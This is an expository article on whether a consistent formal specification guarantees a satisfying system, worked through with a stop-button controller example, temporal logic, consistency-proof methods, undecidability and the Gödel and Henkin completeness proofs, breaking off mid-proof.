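# Whether a Consistent Set of Formal Specifications Guarantees That a Satisfying System Exists

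## What it means for a specification to be consistent and for a system to satisfy it

A formal specification is a set of sentences in a formal language that states what a system must do. Engineers write specifications for circuits, protocols and control software, and the axioms of a mathematical theory have the same form. A specification is consistent if no one can derive a contradiction from it. A consistency proof is attractive because it needs only the text of the specification, not a working system. Whether such a proof guarantees that some system meets the specification depends on the logic of the sentences and on what "system" means.

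In 1899 the mathematician David Hilbert published a set of axioms for geometry. The logician Gottlob Frege wrote to him that axioms are true propositions and therefore cannot contradict one another. Hilbert replied that he had been saying the reverse, that if the axioms do not contradict one another, then they are true and the things they define exist. This was for him "the criterion of truth and existence." In *On consistency and existence in mathematics*, Dean (2020) takes from this exchange the question of whether the consistency of a set of axioms entails the existence of a model, a mathematical structure in which the axioms are true. Such a structure is enough for geometry, but someone who specifies a machine wants an actual machine, so there are several more steps between consistency and existence.

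### A controller with a stop button

A small example can carry most of these steps. A controller has one input, b, which is true while the stop button is down, and one output, w, which is true while the machine is working. Its specification has two requirements:

- S1: whenever the button is down, the machine is not working.
- S2: the machine works infinitely often, so that after every moment there is a later one at which it works.

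S2 is there to exclude the controller that meets S1 by never running the machine at all.

First-order logic is the logic of "not", "and", "if", "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃), where the quantifiers range over individual objects. It can express both requirements if the objects are moments of time. Write t < u for "t is earlier than u", B(t) for "the button is down at t" and W(t) for "the machine works at t". The specification then has four sentences, two about the order of time and two about the controller:

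- ∀t ¬(t < t): no moment is earlier than itself (the order is irreflexive).
- ∀t∀u∀v (t < u ∧ u < v → t < v): if t is earlier than u and u is earlier than v, then t is earlier than v (the order is transitive).
- S1: ∀t (B(t) → ¬W(t)).
- S2: ∀t∃u (t < u ∧ W(u)).

### Derivations and consistency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the following standard definitions in full. A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, built from the simplest strings by explicit rules. The language above includes B(t) → ¬W(t) but not →)B∀. A sentence is a formula in which every variable is bound by a quantifier. S1 is a sentence, but W(t) is not, because no quantifier binds t.

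A derivation is a finite series of steps from premises to a conclusion, where each step follows a rule of some stated proof system. Let c name a particular moment. From S1, the rule for "for all" gives B(c) → ¬W(c). With the extra premise B(c), the rule for "if" then gives ¬W(c). This completes the derivation, and none of its steps depends on what the letters mean.

A set of sentences is consistent if there is no sentence θ such that one can derive both θ and ¬θ from the set. S1 together with B(c) is consistent, but adding W(c) makes it inconsistent, since the derivation just given still yields ¬W(c).

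In classical logic, every sentence can be derived from a contradiction, so a set of sentences is consistent exactly when at least one sentence cannot be derived from it. This matters in practice because engineers cannot rely on any proof from an inconsistent specification. They could use the same specification to prove both that a machine never overheats and that it always does.

Anyone can check a proof that a set of specifications is inconsistent, because it is a finite derivation of a contradiction from finitely many of the set's sentences. Consistency, however, is a claim about all possible derivations, so a long search that finds no contradiction does not prove it.

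### Structures, truth and models

Derivations manipulate symbols without using their meanings. A structure supplies those meanings. It consists of a non-empty collection of objects, called the domain, and an assignment of an object to each name, a set of objects to each one-place predicate, and a set of ordered pairs of objects to each two-place predicate. One structure for the controller has the numbers 0, 1, 2, … as its domain, their usual order as <, the set of odd numbers as B, and the set of even numbers as W.

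Whether a sentence is true in a structure is defined by how the sentence is built. W(c) is true if the object that c names belongs to the set for W. ¬θ is true exactly when θ is not true, and θ ∧ ψ is true when both parts are. A "for all" sentence is true when every object in the domain meets its condition, and a "there is" sentence is true when at least one does. In the odd-and-even structure, S1 is true because no odd number is even, and S2 is true because every number has a larger even number. If the structure is changed so that B contains every number from 3 upwards and W contains only 0, 1 and 2, S1 is still true, but S2 is false because no number greater than 2 belongs to W.

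A model of a set of sentences is a structure in which all of them are true, and a set is satisfiable if it has at least one model. (A model in this sense is not a trained neural network.) The controller's specification is satisfiable because the odd-and-even structure is a model of all four of its sentences. The set containing S1, B(c) and W(c) is unsatisfiable because the object c names would have to be in both B and W, and S1 is true only if B and W have no members in common.

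### Why a model proves consistency

Consistency is defined in terms of derivations and satisfiability in terms of structures, so the definitions alone do not connect them. One half of the connection is the soundness theorem, which states that if θ is derivable from a set of sentences, then θ is true in every model of that set. The proof goes through the rules one at a time. For example, one rule leads from θ and ψ to θ ∧ ψ. In any structure where θ and ψ are both true, θ ∧ ψ is true by the definition of truth, so the rule cannot lead from truths to a falsehood. The quantifier rules need more care. One may generalize a statement about c to all moments only if c occurs in none of the premises. Without that restriction, one could infer "the machine always works" from "the machine works at c", and soundness would fail.

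Once every rule has passed this check, we can prove the easy direction, that a specification with a model is consistent. Suppose someone could derive both θ and ¬θ from such a specification. By soundness, both would be true in the model, which is impossible because ¬θ is true only when θ is not. Since the odd-and-even structure is a model of S1 and S2, they do not contradict each other, and we can conclude this without surveying derivations.

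Hilbert argued this way in 1899. He took pairs of real numbers from a certain field as his points and triples as his lines, and concluded that any contradiction in his geometry would also appear in the arithmetic of that field. He relied on soundness but could not yet state it as a theorem because, as Dean points out, his book contains no formal proof system.

The converse, that something satisfies every consistent specification, is harder to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a consistent specification cannot be assumed to have even a model, because the proof system may have too few rules. For example, suppose we remove the rule that leads from a "for all" sentence to its instances and keep the rest. S1, B(c) and W(c) now form a consistent set, because deriving a contradiction from them required the missing rule, but they still have no model. Consistency is always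 relative to a proof system, and how much it shows depends on how strong that system is. For first-order logic with its usual rules, Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that every consistent set has a model. His result establishes the converse for that one logic and for one meaning of "satisfy".

### The same example in temporal logic

Computer scientists more often write requirements like S1 and S2 in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) describes as the most widely used temporal logic in computer science. In LTL time is the series 0, 1, 2, …, and each number stands for one state in a run of the system. Three operators replace the quantifiers over moments:

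- Gφ is true at a step if φ holds at that step and at every later one.
- Fφ is true at a step if φ holds at that step or at some later one.
- Xφ is true at a step if φ holds at the next one.

S1 becomes G(b → ¬w), and S2 becomes GF w. F w is true at a step if the machine works then or later. GF w requires this at every step, so there is never a last step at which the machine works. The reverse order, FG w, is much stronger, because it requires the machine to work without a break from some step onwards. Neither S1 nor S2 needs X, but the engineers would use it if they wanted to allow the machine one step to stop, with G(b → X¬w).

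GF requirements are common in practice. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues present an algorithm that generates digital designs automatically from specifications. It handles conditions in which one list of GF requirements implies another.

The two notations match closely. G translates into a "for all" over later moments and F into a "there is", while b and w become the predicates B and W. However, F and G in LTL include the present step, whereas the first-order form of S2 requires a strictly later moment. This makes no difference to GF w on the series 0, 1, 2, …, because applying the condition at t + 1 gives a working step after t. More importantly, LTL has the number series built in, whereas the four first-order sentences require only an irreflexive and transitive order, so the moments need not be 0, 1, 2, … or even lie on a single line.

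### One behaviour or a rule for many

A model of S1 and S2 in LTL is one behaviour, meaning an infinite sequence of inputs and outputs. The odd-and-even structure is the behaviour in which the machine works at step 0, the button is down at step 1, the machine works at step 2, and so on for ever. Whoever constructs this model chooses both the outputs and the button presses, but a real controller chooses only the outputs. The button presses come from its environment, which is whatever chooses the inputs.

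A controller is a rule, and the obvious one is to run the machine exactly when the button is up. This rule produces a different behaviour for each sequence of button presses.

| Button | Machine under the rule | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never down | Works at every step | true | true |
| Down at every odd step | Works at every even step | true | true |
| Down from step 3 onwards | Works at steps 0, 1 and 2, then never again | true | false |

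The middle row is the model that proved the specification consistent. The bottom row comes from the same controller. The model does not show whether some other rule would avoid the bottom row, which is the question of realizability.

*Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (Pnueli 2006) describes deriving a program from a specification as converting a relation into a function. For example, the relation x = y² specifies a program that computes the square root of x. Checking a proposed pair of numbers takes one multiplication, but computing y from x requires a method for finding square roots. S1 and S2 also define a relation, between input sequences and output sequences, and a model is a single pair that satisfies it. A controller must produce an output sequence for every input sequence, one step at a time. The rule it follows is usually called a strategy, which is a function from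 the history so far and the newest input to the next output.

This changes what "satisfies" means. The University of Toronto lecture slides *LTL Semantics* define it for a transition system, which is a set of states with the permitted moves between them. A state satisfies a formula if every path from it does, and the transition system satisfies the formula if every initial state does. In a single behaviour either GF w or its negation is true, but the controller in the table satisfies neither, because some of its behaviours make GF w true and others make it false. So a single test run does not show that a controller satisfies S2 or that it always breaks S2.

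"A satisfying system exists" can mean that some structure, called a model, makes the sentences true. It can also mean that there is a program or strategy whose behaviours are all correct, or that a particular artefact behaves correctly. The artefact might be a circuit on a board, or a learned agent, whose behaviour comes from training a neural network rather than from a written program or a proof. A theorem about a strategy applies to an artefact only to the extent that the artefact carries out that strategy. Whether a circuit does so depends on how it was manufactured and how worn it is. Nobody wrote down the learned agent's strategy, so one first has to find out what the agent does.

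Someone who holds a consistency proof and wants a working system has to answer these questions, in this order:

1. Is the specification consistent, and in which proof system?
2. Does every consistent specification in this logic have a model?
3. Is any of the models the one that the specification's authors meant?
4. Can that model be finite, or at least computable, so that an algorithm can decide its basic relations?
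5. Can a single strategy meet the specification whatever the environment does?
6. If the specification describes an idealised agent, has anyone proved that such an agent exists, or that it cannot?
7. Can training find a system that satisfies the specification?
8. Does the particular agent that came out of training satisfy it?

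## How to prove a specification consistent

Since every sentence follows from a contradiction, verification against an inconsistent specification always succeeds, whatever the machine does. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) gives examples in B, a method for developing software from specifications by proof. One specification declares a natural number v, requires both v = 0 and v = 1, and then asserts that 0 = 1. Most B tools will report it as "100% proven". Another requires a function f on the natural numbers with f(x) > f(y) whenever x < y. No such function exists, because f(0), f(1), f(2), … would be an infinite decreasing sequence of natural numbers. The tools pass this specification too, and a human reader could easily miss the contradiction.

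B is designed to leave the question until implementation, when the developer must give v an actual value and will fail. Even a dummy implementation serves as a check. But Jaeger and Hardin point out that some assurance levels of the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of products, require a formal specification of the security policy and no formal implementation. A contradiction can then go unnoticed, and a dishonest developer who finds it can prove whatever the customer asks for. Someone therefore has to prove consistency separately.

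### Exhibiting a finite model

The easiest way to prove a specification consistent is to give a finite model. Any model proves consistency, by soundness, and if the domain is finite, a person or a program can check each sentence by going through the objects. Hilbert and his assistant Paul Bernays called this the method of exhibition. For example, the controller specification without S2 has a model with a single moment. The domain is {0}, < holds between nothing, B is empty and W contains 0. S1 and the two sentences about order are true in this model.

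S1 is true in this model only because the button is never down. Jaeger and Hardin mention tools that guard against this. For each requirement of the form "for all x, if P then Q", the tools also need a proof that some x satisfies P. The controller passes this stricter check in a model with two moments, one with the button down and one with the machine working.

Once S2 is restored, the specifications have no finite model. S2 requires every moment to have a later one, so in a finite domain a series of successively later moments must eventually repeat a moment. Transitivity then makes that moment earlier than itself, which irreflexivity forbids. Dean recounts that Hilbert and Bernays used an order of this kind in 1934 as an example of axioms that only an infinite domain can satisfy. Nobody can inspect an infinite structure object by object, so the consistency proof has to take another form.

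### Interpreting the specification in a trusted theory

The odd-and-even structure is an infinite model of all four sentences, but knowing that S2 is true in it requires a proof in arithmetic that every number has a larger even number. One can leave out the structure and translate the sentences into arithmetic instead. If t < u is read as the usual order of the natural numbers, B(t) as "t is odd" and W(t) as "t is even", each of the four sentences becomes a theorem of arithmetic. The steps of a derivation do not depend on what the letters mean, so any derivation of a contradiction from the original four sentences would translate into a derivation of a contradiction from theorems of arithmetic. The specification is therefore consistent if arithmetic is. Logicians call this a relative consistency proof.

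In 1899, Hilbert proved geometry consistent by building a model of it from numbers. He built the points and lines from the field of numbers that can be reached from 1 by finitely many additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and applications of √(1 + x²). A point (x, y) lies on a line (u, v, w) when ux + vy + w = 0. The field is countable because each number in it comes from a finite sequence of these operations, so the model uses only a small part of the real numbers.

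Hilbert used the same technique to show that one axiom does not follow from others. One principle of geometry states that two circles intersect if one of them has points both inside and outside the other. The axioms of incidence, order, congruence and parallels hold over the field just described, but this principle fails there, so it does not follow from them. Engineers can use the technique to check whether a requirement is redundant. In the structure where the machine stops for good after moment 2, S2 is false and the other three sentences are true, so S2 does not follow from them.

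### Frege's objection to Hilbert's proofs

Frege agreed with Hilbert that an example proves consistency. He wrote to Hilbert that the only way he knew to show that requirements do not contradict one another was "to point to an object that has all those properties". Hilbert believed that existence follows from consistency, but Frege held that it never does, and gave the example of an intelligent, omnipresent and omnipotent being.

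Frege also denied that Hilbert had pointed to the right objects, since a pair of numbers is not a point in space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* explains that Frege took consistency to be a property of the thoughts that sentences express, so changing what "point" means changes which thoughts are being tested. The entry gives the example of "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". In first-order form these are N(j) and ¬D(j), which are consistent because both are true if j is the number 7, N is the set of primes and D is the set of numbers greater than 12. But a nightmare is a kind of dream, so the two sentences as ordinarily meant cannot both be true.

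Scholars disagree about whether this was Frege's real objection, because he never put it in these terms. On another reading, he failed to see that Hilbert's method does establish what Hilbert claimed. Either way, the example is a fair warning to engineers, because a consistency proof takes account only of the connections written into the specification. Suppose the controller's specification gains a predicate M(t), for "the blade is moving", and requires W(c) and ¬M(c) at some moment c. The machine cannot work with a still blade, but no contradiction can be derived until someone adds ∀t (W(t) → M(t)).

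### Proving that no derivation ends in a contradiction

A relative proof shows that a theory is consistent on the assumption that another theory is. Hilbert saw that this chain of assumptions has to end somewhere, and in 1900 he called for a "direct" consistency proof for the arithmetic of the real numbers. Frege replied that such a method would be immensely important, but he suspected that it would still involve exhibiting an example. Hilbert took some 25 years to say clearly what a direct proof would be. Derivations are finite objects, so one can try to prove that none ends in a contradiction by studying the derivations themselves, without mentioning any structure.

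Gerhard Gentzen did so for first-order logic in his dissertation of 1934–35. His system, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* sets out in full, works with sequents. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ has a list of formulas on each side, and it means that if everything in Γ holds, then at least one formula in Δ holds. Every derivation starts from sequents of the form A ⇒ A. The rules for the connectives and quantifiers build larger formulas from smaller ones. For example, one rule for "not" leads from Γ ⇒ Δ, A to ¬A, Γ ⇒ Δ. Only one rule, called cut, makes a formula disappear:

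- From Γ ⇒ Δ, A and A, Λ ⇒ Θ, infer Γ, Λ ⇒ Δ, Θ.

The cut rule corresponds to the use of a lemma. It combines a derivation that establishes A with one that relies on A, and A does not appear in the result. Gentzen proved that every derivable sequent also has a derivation without cut. In a cut-free derivation no formula disappears, so each formula is part of some formula in the last line, counting an instance A(t) as part of ∀x A(x). This is the subformula property, and it implies consistency. A contradiction corresponds to the empty sequent, which has no formulas on either side. A cut-free derivation of it could contain only empty sequents, but every derivation has to start from some A ⇒ A, so the empty sequent cannot be derived.

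The method also works on a small specification, S1 and B(c), which is consistent if no cut-free derivation ends in S1, B(c) ⇒ with nothing on the right. By the subformula property, such a derivation contains only S1, B(c), instances of S1 and their parts. The rules put W(t) only on the right of the arrow, so the derivation cannot start from W(t) ⇒ W(t) and has to start from B(c) ⇒ B(c). Only the rule for "if" can remove B(c) from the right. It leads from Γ ⇒ Δ, A and C, Λ ⇒ Θ to A → C, Γ, Λ ⇒ Δ, Θ. But the derivation of the second premise also starts from B(c) ⇒ B(c), so Θ still contains B(c). Every sequent in the derivation therefore has B(c) on the right, so the derivation cannot end in S1, B(c) ⇒, and the specification is consistent.

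Cut elimination is useful for reasoning about derivations but often impractical to carry out. In the worst case, a derivation of height 3 whose longest cut formula has length 2 grows to height 4⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A more serious limit is that Gentzen's theorem concerns pure logic. A theory's own axioms usually break the symmetry of the rules, and one cannot in general remove a cut whose formula is an axiom. In Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, even a partial version of the method fails because the induction axioms can be arbitrarily complex.

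Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent. He assigned an ordinal to every derivation of a contradiction. Ordinals are generalised counting numbers that can also measure infinite orderings. He then gave a procedure that turns any such derivation into another with a smaller ordinal. Ordinals cannot decrease for ever, so no such derivation exists. The ordinals in this proof all lie below ε₀, the first ordinal α for which ω^α = α, where ω is the first infinite ordinal.

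By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory can prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency if it contains a modest amount of arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent must therefore use a principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, namely induction up to ε₀. Gentzen also showed that Peano arithmetic proves induction up to each smaller ordinal, so no smaller ordinal would have been enough for his proof.

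To prove the consistency of a specification that contains arithmetic or set theory, as B's logic does, one must assume something that the specification does not itself prove. Much weaker specifications do not have this problem. Dean argues that even Hilbert's geometry of 1899, without its stronger continuity axioms, has a consistency proof in primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory of calculation with natural numbers.

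### Why there is no general test

All these proofs take some ingenuity, and an engineer would prefer a program that checks whether any given specification is consistent. Frege argued in 1903 that such a general test would be too powerful to be plausible. A sentence φ follows from a set Γ exactly when Γ together with ¬φ is inconsistent, so the test would make every theorem effortless to prove. To prove the Pythagorean theorem, for example, one would only have to add its negation to the axioms of geometry and run the test.

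Mathematicians find proofs hard, but that doesn't prove that no test exists. Perhaps proofs are hard only because nobody has yet discovered the test. Hilbert expected someone to discover it, and in 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the task of finding it as the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing confirmed Frege's suspicion in 1936. Turing showed how to construct, for any computing machine T and input n, a first-order sentence φ that is derivable if and only if T eventually halts on n. A consistency test applied to ¬φ would return "inconsistent" exactly when T halts on n. Turing had also proved that no algorithm decides, for every machine and input, whether the machine halts, so no algorithm decides consistency for every finite set of first-order sentences. Frege had also suspected that nobody could ever prove consistency without exhibiting an object,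 a stronger claim that Gentzen's direct proofs count against.

Dean also describes exactly how hard the problem is. A specification is consistent if every derivation from it avoids contradiction, and a program can check any single derivation. Logicians call a question of this form Π⁰₁, where Π stands for "for all" and the 1 for a single block of quantifiers. Consistency is Π⁰₁-complete, which means that an algorithm can turn any other Π⁰₁ question into a question about whether one sentence is consistent.

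Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first counterexample. Turing's construction gives a sentence φ for this machine, and ¬φ is consistent exactly if the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, a search for a contradiction in ¬φ will eventually end. If it is true, the search will run forever, and we can't tell which case holds from how long the search has run. No other program can confirm the consistency of every consistent sentence either. If one existed, we could run it alongside the search for a contradiction, and one of the two would always stop. This would give a general test for consistency, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

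### Fragments with a decision procedure

Restricting the form of the sentences can bring an algorithm back. In propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, a program can try every assignment of true and false to the letters. The Bernays–Schönfinkel class, which takes its name from a paper of 1928, allows quantifiers in a fixed order. Its sentences have the form

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ∀y₁ … ∀yₘ φ,

where φ contains no quantifiers and no function symbols. If such a sentence is satisfiable, it has a model with at most max(1, n) objects, as *On the Expressive Completeness of Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey Separation Logic* (2018) records. If the sentence also contains names for objects, the bound rises by one for each name.

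*Paxos Made EPR* (2017), which uses the class to verify protocols for distributed computers, gives the reason for the bound. One replaces each existential variable by a new name and then replaces each "for all" by its instances for those names. For the controller, keep the two sentences about order and S1, and replace S2 by the requirement that the machine can work again after a stop:

∃x ∃y (B(x) ∧ x < y ∧ W(y)).

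The specification has two existential quantifiers, so two objects, a and b, are enough if it has any model. The new requirement becomes B(a), a < b and W(b). Irreflexivity has two instances, transitivity has eight and S1 has two. These sentences contain eight atomic statements, such as B(a) and b < a, and a program can try all 2⁸ = 256 ways of making them true or false. The sentences are all true when B holds only of a, W holds only of b, and a < b is the only true statement about order. This is a model, so the specification is consistent.

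Suppose another engineer adds ∀t∀u (B(t) ∧ t < u → ¬W(u)), so that the machine never works again once someone has pressed the button. With t = a and u = b, this contradicts B(a), a < b and W(b), so all 256 assignments fail. Larger domains fail too. If a larger model existed, we could discard every object except those that a and b name. The "for all" sentences would still hold for the remaining objects, so we would have a model with at most two objects.

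The original S2, ∀t∃u (t < u ∧ W(u)), lies outside the class because its ∃ comes after a ∀. The later moment u depends on t, so one has to replace u with a function f(t) rather than a single name, as *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) describes. This function maps moments to moments, so it can be applied to its own output, which produces infinitely many names: a, f(a), f(f(a)) and so on. The set of names stays finite if the functions cannot form such a loop. For example, if every message has a sender, a function maps messages to computers, and the set of names is finite as long as no function maps computers back to messages. *Paxos Made EPR* relies on an extension of the class that allows such functions. *On Generalizing Decidable Standard Prefix Classes of First-Order Logic* (2017) describes another decidable extension, which restricts which variables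 may occur together instead of fixing the order of the quantifiers.

### Running a prover and a model finder together

An engineer can run two programs on the same specification. A prover searches for a derivation of a contradiction, and a model finder searches for a model, usually by trying domains of size 1, 2, 3 and so on. *On Semantic Generalizations of the Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey Class with Finite or Co-finite Spectra* (2010) alternates steps of the two searches. This gives a decision procedure for any class in which every satisfiable sentence has a finite model, because one of the searches must succeed. Outside such classes both may run forever, as they do on the controller's original four sentences if the prover keeps generating new moments. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can determine in advance, for every specification, whether a finite model exists.

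| Prover | Model finder | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Derives a contradiction | Finds nothing | The specification is inconsistent, and the derivation shows which sentences clash. |
| Runs out of new inferences | Any result | The specification is consistent, provided that the prover's search left nothing out. |
| Still running | Finds a model | The specification is consistent, and its authors can inspect the model. |
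| Reaches the time limit | Reaches the time limit | Nothing. There may be a long derivation of a contradiction, a large finite model, or only infinite models. |

Large specifications often fall in the last row of the table. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues examined SUMO, a collection of axioms for common-sense concepts. The version they used has 55,588 formulas. Its developers had believed it consistent until provers in a competition found a contradiction, and more were found after each repair. Model finders help little at this scale because the models are too large or infinite. Schulz and colleagues therefore extracted subsets of related axioms and gave a prover three seconds on each. This method can show that SUMO is inconsistent, since a contradiction in any subset is a contradiction in the whole, but it can't show that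 SUMO is consistent, even if every subset tested is.

Of 48,600 runs, 653 found a contradiction, 6,566 showed the subset to be satisfiable, and 41,381 reached the time limit. Every contradiction involved the same axiom, which was meant to define the union of two sets, but whoever wrote it had used "is an instance of" instead of "is a member of". After removing it, Schulz and colleagues found no further contradictions and called SUMO consistent "to the best of our knowledge". They were right not to claim more, because about 85 per cent of the original runs had timed out, and there could still be a contradiction that takes longer than three seconds to find or that needs axioms from several of the subsets.

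## How a consistent first-order specification yields a model

If someone proves a first-order specification consistent by exhibiting a structure that satisfies it, the specification already has a model. A proof in Gentzen's style exhibits no structure, and it may succeed only because the rules are too weak to produce a contradiction, as in the example where the rule for instances of "for all" was missing. Gödel's completeness theorem excludes this possibility for first-order logic with its usual rules.

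In their 1928 textbook, Hilbert and Ackermann asked whether their rules could derive every formula that is correct in all domains. They left the question open, noting only that the rules had always been sufficient in practice. As Dean recounts, Bernays had settled the question for propositional logic ten years earlier. Gödel settled it for first-order logic in his 1929 dissertation, which he rewrote for publication in 1930.

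### Two forms of the theorem

A sentence is valid if it is true in every structure. For example, ∀t (W(t) → W(t)) is true whatever moments there are and whenever the machine works. The theorem has two forms:

- Every valid sentence is provable, which means that one can derive it without premises.
- Every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model.

The second form is a model existence theorem, so a proof that a set of sentences is consistent also shows that it has a model. The first form follows from the second. If θ is valid, then ¬θ is true in no structure, so {¬θ} has no model and, by the second form, is inconsistent. Since ¬θ leads to a contradiction, θ is provable.

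In the other direction, the sentences of a finite specification can be joined with "and" into a single sentence γ. If the specification has no model, then γ is false in every structure, so ¬γ is valid and, by the first form, provable. But γ is also derivable from the specification, which is therefore inconsistent. So every consistent finite specification has a model.

This argument does not cover infinite sets, because a sentence is finite and cannot be the conjunction of infinitely many others. The second form does cover them, and it is equivalent to a stronger version of the first, which says that if θ is true in every model of a set Γ, then θ is derivable from Γ. Suppose the second form holds and θ is true in every model of Γ. Then Γ together with ¬θ has no model, so it is inconsistent, and Γ proves θ. Conversely, suppose the stronger version holds and Γ has no model. Then a contradiction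 is vacuously true in every model of Γ, so it is derivable from Γ.

For an engineer, the stronger version means that any first-order safety property that holds in every model of the specification has a proof from the specification. Kennedy (2006), in *Gödel*, reports the mathematician Andreas Blass's observation that this proof is a uniform reason for the property to hold in every model, when it might have held in each one for a different, accidental reason.

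The usual way to prove consistency was to exhibit a model. Gödel concluded from his completeness theorem that this method never fails for lack of a model, because a first-order specification has one whenever no contradiction can be derived from it. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find the model.

### Gödel's reply to Brouwer and Hilbert

In the introduction to his dissertation, Gödel considered whether the completeness theorem needed a proof. He noted that L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who rejected nonconstructive existence proofs, had stressed that one cannot conclude from consistency "without further ado" that a model can be constructed. Someone on Hilbert's side might reply that existence in mathematics means consistency, which would leave nothing to prove.

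Gödel rejected this reply. Suppose some statement φ about the real numbers is unsolvable, so that neither φ nor ¬φ is derivable from Hilbert's axioms for them. The axioms then remain consistent whether we add φ or ¬φ. If existence meant consistency, one structure would satisfy the axioms and φ, and another would satisfy the axioms and ¬φ. But mathematicians can prove that all structures satisfying these axioms are copies of one another, so the same sentences are true in all of them. Anyone who equates existence with consistency must therefore assume that no one will ever prove a problem unsolvable, and Gödel saw no reason to assume that. He had no example of an unsolvable problem in 1929, but his 1931 incompleteness theorem provided one for arithmetic.

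Kennedy points out that the argument depends on Hilbert's axioms being second-order, meaning they quantify over sets of numbers as well as numbers, and that the completeness theorem fails for second-order logic. If the axioms were first-order, the completeness theorem would provide both structures without any conflict, because first-order axioms for the real numbers have models that are not copies of one another. Kennedy speculates that Gödel included the argument because his theorem seemed to confirm the principle he was attacking. Gödel left the passage out of the published article, and nobody knows why.

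### Adding witnesses

Henkin (1949), in *The Completeness of the First-Order Functional Calculus*, published the proof that most textbooks now follow. Henkin (1996), in *The Discovery of My Completeness Proofs*, recalls that he found it after a year of trying to prove a result about which functions have names in a theory of types devised by his teacher, Alonzo Church. His proof uses names as the objects of the model. The version below is for a countable language, one whose sentences can be listed as σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, ….

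Suppose we build a structure from a consistent set by using its names as objects and letting a predicate hold of a name exactly when the set contains the sentence applying that predicate to that name. The structure can fail to satisfy the set in two ways. The set containing ∃x W(x) and ¬W(a), where W(x) means that the machine works at x, is consistent. But a is its only name and W(a) is false in the structure, so ∃x W(x) is false too. The set containing only W(a) ∨ W(b) is also consistent, but it contains neither W(a) nor W(b), so both are false in the structure and so is W(a) ∨ W(b). Henkin avoids the first problem by adding names and the second by adding sentences.

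For every formula φ(x) with one free variable, he adds a new constant c, called a witness. In the usual modern version, the set also gains the sentence

∃x φ(x) → φ(c),

which means that if anything satisfies φ, then c does. The sentence does not claim that anything satisfies φ.

Adding the sentence ∃x φ(x) → φ(c) to a consistent set Γ cannot introduce a contradiction if the constant c occurs in neither Γ nor φ(x). If it did, Γ would prove the negation of that sentence, and so would prove both ∃x φ(x) and ¬φ(c). Since c does not occur in Γ or φ(x), we could generalize ¬φ(c) to ∀x ¬φ(x). This contradicts ∃x φ(x), so Γ would already have been inconsistent.

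The new constants create new formulas, such as c < x, which also need witnesses. We therefore add a second batch of constants for formulas that contain constants from the first, then a third, and so on without end. If Γ and all the new sentences together led to a contradiction, its derivation would use only finitely many of the new sentences. By the argument above, we could remove these one at a time, starting with the last one added, and still have a contradiction, so Γ itself would be inconsistent.

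In 1949 Henkin completed the set as described below, added witnesses, completed the larger set, and so on. His 1947 dissertation added all the witnesses first. Textbooks such as LibreTexts' *The Completeness Theorem* use the 1947 order, which is simpler because the set then needs to be completed only once.

### Completing the theory

A set of sentences is complete if it contains either σ or ¬σ for every sentence σ of its language. Lindenbaum's lemma, named after the Polish logician Adolf Lindenbaum, states that every consistent set is part of a complete consistent set. To build one, start with the set that includes the witness sentences and call it Γ₀. Then go through the list of sentences:

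- If Γₙ remains consistent when σₙ is added, then Γₙ₊₁ is Γₙ with σₙ.
- If it does not, then Γₙ₊₁ is Γₙ with ¬σₙ.

The second case preserves consistency because a set that becomes inconsistent when σₙ is added already proves ¬σₙ. So every Γₙ is consistent. Let Γ\* contain all the sentences in any of these sets. A derivation of a contradiction from Γ\* would use only finitely many sentences, all of which would already be in some Γₙ, so Γ\* is also consistent. It is complete because the construction added either σₙ or ¬σₙ for every sentence σₙ.

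Γ\* also contains every sentence that it proves. If Γ\* proved σ but did not contain it, Γ\* would contain ¬σ and be inconsistent.

### The step that no program can carry out

Each stage of the procedure depends on whether a set of sentences is consistent, and Church and Turing showed that no program can decide this in general. The procedure still defines Γ\*, because each set is either consistent or not, and the procedure specifies what to do in either case. The starting set and the order of the list therefore determine Γ\* completely, though it may be uncomputable.

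The claim that each set either is or is not consistent uses the law of excluded middle, which Brouwer did not accept for infinite collections. Gödel anticipated an objection of this kind, that his own proof might be circular. His theorem states that every formula is either refutable or satisfiable, which is a kind of decidability, and the law of excluded middle already seems to imply that every problem is decidable. According to Kennedy, Gödel answered that the law implies only that a problem can be solved by some imaginable means, whereas the theorem implies that it can be solved by rules fixed in advance. This answers the charge of circularity but does not provide a way to find the model.

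Henkin recognized a similar drawback in his method. It also gives a short completeness proof for propositional logic, but he preferred the longer proofs there because they provide a way to find a derivation of any given valid formula, while his shows only that a derivation exists.

### Building a structure out of the constants

The model's domain is the set of constants, and each constant names itself. W holds of c exactly when the sentence W(c) is in Γ\*, and c < d holds exactly when the sentence c < d is in Γ\*. So an atomic sentence, one without connectives or quantifiers, is true in the model exactly when it is in Γ\*. It remains to show the same for every other sentence.

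The proof is by induction on the number of connectives and quantifiers in a sentence. We need to consider only "not", "and" and "there is", because they can express the others. For example, ∀x φ(x) is equivalent to ¬∃x ¬φ(x). In each case we assume that the claim holds for all simpler sentences.

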